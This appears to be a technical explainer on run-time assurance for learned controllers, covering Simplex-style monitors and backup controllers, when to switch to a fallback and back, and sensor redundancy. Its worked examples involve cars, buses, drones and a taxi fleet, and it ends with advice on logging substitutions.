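Run-time assurance means checking a controller's actions while it runs and overriding unsafe ones. In a common form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller such as a learned policy normally runs the system. A monitor checks whether the system is getting close to danger, and if it is, a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so engineers can retrain the policy without redoing the argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the policy. For a self-driving car, pulling over may be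 enough.

The handover has to happen while the backup can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. A car that brakes at a rate $a$ can stop within a distance $d$ only if its speed satisfies

$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}$$

The car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second when braking at 8 metres per second squared, or 35 metres if the monitor takes half a second to react.

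On the bus line where deviations grow by 20% per stop, suppose drivers can make up at most one minute per stop. A bus is then recoverable if it is less than five minutes late. Suppose the reading fails when a bus is one minute late, and the operator enters the average of 0 instead. The bus will be 4.3 minutes late after eight stops and 5.2 after nine. The monitor has to switch by the eighth stop, while the bus is still recoverable, so it must check the predicted next state as well as the current one. It also needs its own source for the delay, because the policy's input stays at 0.

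Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps it balanced. Their monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pole and the arm that carries it. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of a cautious estimate of the region from which the pole can be rebalanced. After a strong push, the neural network drove the pole towards instability, and the monitor switched control to a simple controller that rebalanced it. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time. In 10,000 samples, the slowest took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

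They left out the check of the predicted next state because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. Real hardware may need more caution than a simulation does. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses several backup controllers, each able to recover from different states. The method was safe in simulation, but on a physical system the researchers had to add safety margins for effects missing from their model.

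### A backup that does not need the lost input

A backup is useless if it depends on the same failed reading as the policy. A second copy of the same equipment may not help either, because one fault can affect both copies. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a safety review should also look for shared power supplies, processors and communication links.

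Nesti and colleagues ran a second experiment with a rover that drove along a corridor with a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The monitor and the backup used only the LiDAR. They limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second near obstacles and to 1 metre per second when it got closer. At the shortest distance, they stopped the rover until a person gave it permission to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within a tenth of a second.

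This backup would still work without the camera, but the neural network used the camera only to recognise a marker at the end of the course. Both controllers steered by the same LiDAR distances, so a LiDAR fault could cause errors in both of them and in the monitor. The experiments did not test a LiDAR fault.

A backup system can be dangerous if it acts on a bad reading. The automatic system that saved the F-16 could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation sensors failed. Its requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor that checks for failed or stale signals.

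No monitor can make up for information that it doesn't receive. Suppose a drone's only forward camera fails. The monitor's data are the same whether the way ahead is clear or a wall blocks it, so it must approve forward flight equally often in both cases. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general form of this limit:

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

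Here $\bar\alpha$ is the maximum allowed chance of approving an unsafe action, and $\beta$ is the chance of failing to approve a useful safe one. The total variation distance $\delta$ measures how much the monitor's data differ between the two cases. If the camera is dead, $\delta$ is 0, so a monitor that approves at most 1% of flights into a wall must block at least 99% of flights along a clear path. If another sensor raises $\delta$ to 0.9, the limit allows both error rates to be 5%.

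Wan and colleagues also warn against letting a policy keep proposing actions until the monitor approves one. If the monitor approves 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of approving at least one of ten unsafe proposals.

### When an alarm should trigger the fallback

Suppose that on 5% of evenings the harbour feed delivers the count from another evening, picked at random. The number looks normal, and acting on it costs 12 on average. The fallback ignores the feed and sends 16 cars, which costs 6. Acting on a correct count costs 0. If $p$ is the share of bad inputs, $d$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate on good inputs, the average cost is

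$$p\,\big[6d + 12(1-d)\big] + (1-p)\,6f$$

| Rule | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Never switch | 0.60 |
| Switch on an alarm, with 90% detection and 10% false alarms | 0.90 |
| Switch on an alarm, with 90% detection and 2% false alarms | 0.44 |
| Switch on an alarm from a perfect detector | 0.30 |
| Always use the fallback | 6.00 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the company does worse with the detector than without it. The detector catches most of the bad inputs, but good inputs are 19 times as common, and each false alarm costs 6. The detector breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 4.7%.

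A simpler rule gives the same result. The company should switch to the fallback only if the chance that the input is bad exceeds the fallback's cost divided by the cost of acting on a bad input. That ratio is one half here. With a 10% false alarm rate, only 32% of alarms are real, so the company should not switch when an alarm sounds, but with a 2% rate, 70% are real, so it should.

A better fallback can therefore make a poor detector worth using. If demand tends to repeat and the past hour's pick-ups are informative, the belief filter costs 2.6 instead of 6. Switching is then worthwhile if an alarm has at least a 22% chance of being real, and the detector with 10% false alarms lowers the average cost from 0.60 to 0.42. More severe harm also lowers the chance needed to justify switching. If acting on a bad count cost 600, a 1% chance would be enough.

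The calculation treats each evening separately, so it understates the harm from long faults in systems where deviations grow. A late alarm also counts as a missed detection for every step before it. False alarms do further harm if people stop trusting the system. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that pilots would probably turn it off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

### Switching back

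Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional Simplex design stays in control permanently after a switch. They developed a way to return control to the network. The taxi company would need a way to do this too, because even with 2% false alarms, its detector raises an alarm about once every 16 evenings, and a permanent switch would then cost 6 every evening.

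Returning control as soon as the alarm ends can cause rapid switching, which engineers call chatter. Chatter can wear out motors, and a fleet's cars would repeatedly turn around. If a detector's score is independent from minute to minute and above a single threshold half the time, control switches about 30 times an hour.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. Nesti and colleagues switched to the fallback when the instability index reached 1 and returned to the network only when it fell below 0.1. Suppose the company in the varying-score example switches to the fallback when its normally distributed score is two standard deviations above the mean and returns when it is two below. It then switches about 1.4 times an hour, counting both directions. The disadvantage is that the fallback stays in use for longer after a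 fault has ended.

After a long outage, the gaps between buses may be far from the planned ones, a situation that was rare in the policy's training. Even once the sensor works again, the fallback should keep control until it has brought the buses back to a range that was common in training, as the backup did with the pole. The rule for returning control can also require several plausible readings in a row, or a person's approval.

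### A drone that turns to look

A policy can also learn to regain information. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, trained one policy to fly a drone around obstacles with depth cameras in almost any arrangement. Their software combines the measurements into one image of the drone's surroundings and adds a mask marking the directions the cameras cover. In training, the drone had one to four cameras in random positions and received a reward for flying in directions it could observe.

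The table shows the results of simulated flights among 37 obstacles, with 1,000 flights per test. The last two columns cover flights where one camera failed mid-flight. Flights that neither reached the goal nor crashed ran out of time.

| Cameras at start | Directions covered | Success | Crash | Success, one camera lost | Crash, one camera lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 78% | 13% | – | – |
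| 2 | 22% | 87% | 9% | 74% | 15% |
| 3 | 31% | 91% | 6% | 85% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 94% | 4% | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 46% | 95% | 3% | – | – |
| 6 | 50% | 94% | 4% | – | – |
| 7 | 55% | 94% | 3% | – | – |

Drones that lost a camera in flight succeeded about as often as drones that started with one camera fewer. Most of the drop in success therefore comes from missing information, and better training for sudden failures could recover little of it. Drones that lost one of two cameras did slightly worse than drones that started with only one, so the sudden change may also do some harm.

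In a test on a real drone, the researchers switched off one camera in flight and simultaneously switched on another that faced the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned about 180 degrees until the working camera faced the goal, and flew on. This was a single demonstration under favourable conditions. The drone could hover while it turned, it estimated its motion from radar and inertial sensors instead of the cameras, and the mask correctly marked the lost camera. The study did not test a frozen camera, which the mask would still mark as working.

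The study also helps in choosing between one flexible policy and several specialised ones. On eight fixed camera arrangements, policies each trained for a single arrangement succeeded in 95% of flights and crashed in 3%, while the flexible policy succeeded in 93% and crashed in 5%. If a crash is very expensive, the lower crash rate may justify storing a separate policy for each likely failure.

### Paying for a reading

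Getting a measurement can take time, as when a drone has to turn, or money, as when someone has to phone the harbour. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) surveys methods for this kind of problem, which also arises in medicine and materials design. The policy chooses an ordinary action and also decides whether to take a measurement. In *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021), a policy balancing a pole on a cart learned to measure only when necessary when each reading carried a penalty.

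Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, calculate the value of a measurement as

$$MV = -c + \gamma \sum_{s} b'(s)\Big[\max_{a} Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_b)\Big]$$

where $c$ is its price, $b'(s)$ is the predicted probability of state $s$, $Q$ is the expected return and $a_b$ is the best action without the measurement. In their example, the best action earns 0.8 on average without a measurement and 1 with one. If future rewards count fully, a measurement is worth buying at a price of up to 0.2.

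Suppose that a call to the harbour costs 2 and that the company learns each evening's true demand by the next day. Demand repeats with probability 0.8, and the pick-ups indicate demand correctly five times out of six. Acting without a call costs 1.7 on average if yesterday was quiet and the pick-ups look quiet, and 0.6 if both indicate a busy evening, so the company shouldn't call in either case. If they disagree, as they do on 30% of evenings, acting without a call costs at least 5.3, and the company should call. Calling only when they disagree costs 1.4 per evening in total, compared with 2 for calling every evening and 2.6 for never calling.

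To save computation, Krale and colleagues choose the ordinary action as if all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, and then decide whether to measure. If each measurement carries a penalty $c$ and the model of the system is correct, this loses at most the total discounted penalty for measuring at every step, which is $10c$ with a discount factor of 0.9. They also found that an earlier learning method always learns never to measure, because it credits measuring and not measuring with the same later results but subtracts the penalty only from measuring.

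Measuring an input can do harm that appears only later. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. The app can send a survey to measure a user's commitment to being active, but frequent surveys reduce the user's engagement. Always sending surveys worked best if they did no harm. Choosing when to send them worked best if they did slight harm and the right suggestion depended on the user's commitment. Never sending them worked best if they did more harm. (The paper's text swaps the two levels of harm, but the layout of its results implies this order.) Harbour staff who get a call every evening might similarly stop answering.

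### What to log

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, recommend planning both the immediate response to an alarm and the later correction of its cause. The correction depends on good records. For each substitution or switch, the operator should store:

- the raw reading, if there was one, and the time at which the sensor took it
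- the substitute, and the version of the average or model that produced it
- the detector's score and the reason for the switch
- the action taken, and which controller chose it
- the true value, if it arrives later or another source supplies it.

It is also useful to keep a record of the events just before an alarm. An example in *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (2023) stores the inputs and outputs of the last 20 steps. That would cover a ten-stop outage on the bus line, but only 20 minutes of a taxi feed that updates every minute. The stored period should be longer than the detector usually takes to raise an alarm.

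These records keep substitutes out of the archive the operator uses to calculate averages. Without them, when the passenger counter fails in a crowd, the software might store the substitute of 16 passengers as a reading. The archive would then look complete, and its average would stay at 16. If the log marks the gaps, the operator can check ticket sales for those periods, correct the substitute to 43 and retrain the policy if necessary.

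The operator should also check a random sample of readings that raised no alarm, because checking only the alarms shows how many were false but not how many faults the detector missed. With 90% detection and 2% false alarms, about one in 187 harbour counts that pass the detector is bad, so the company would need to check several hundred of them to estimate how many faults the detector misses.
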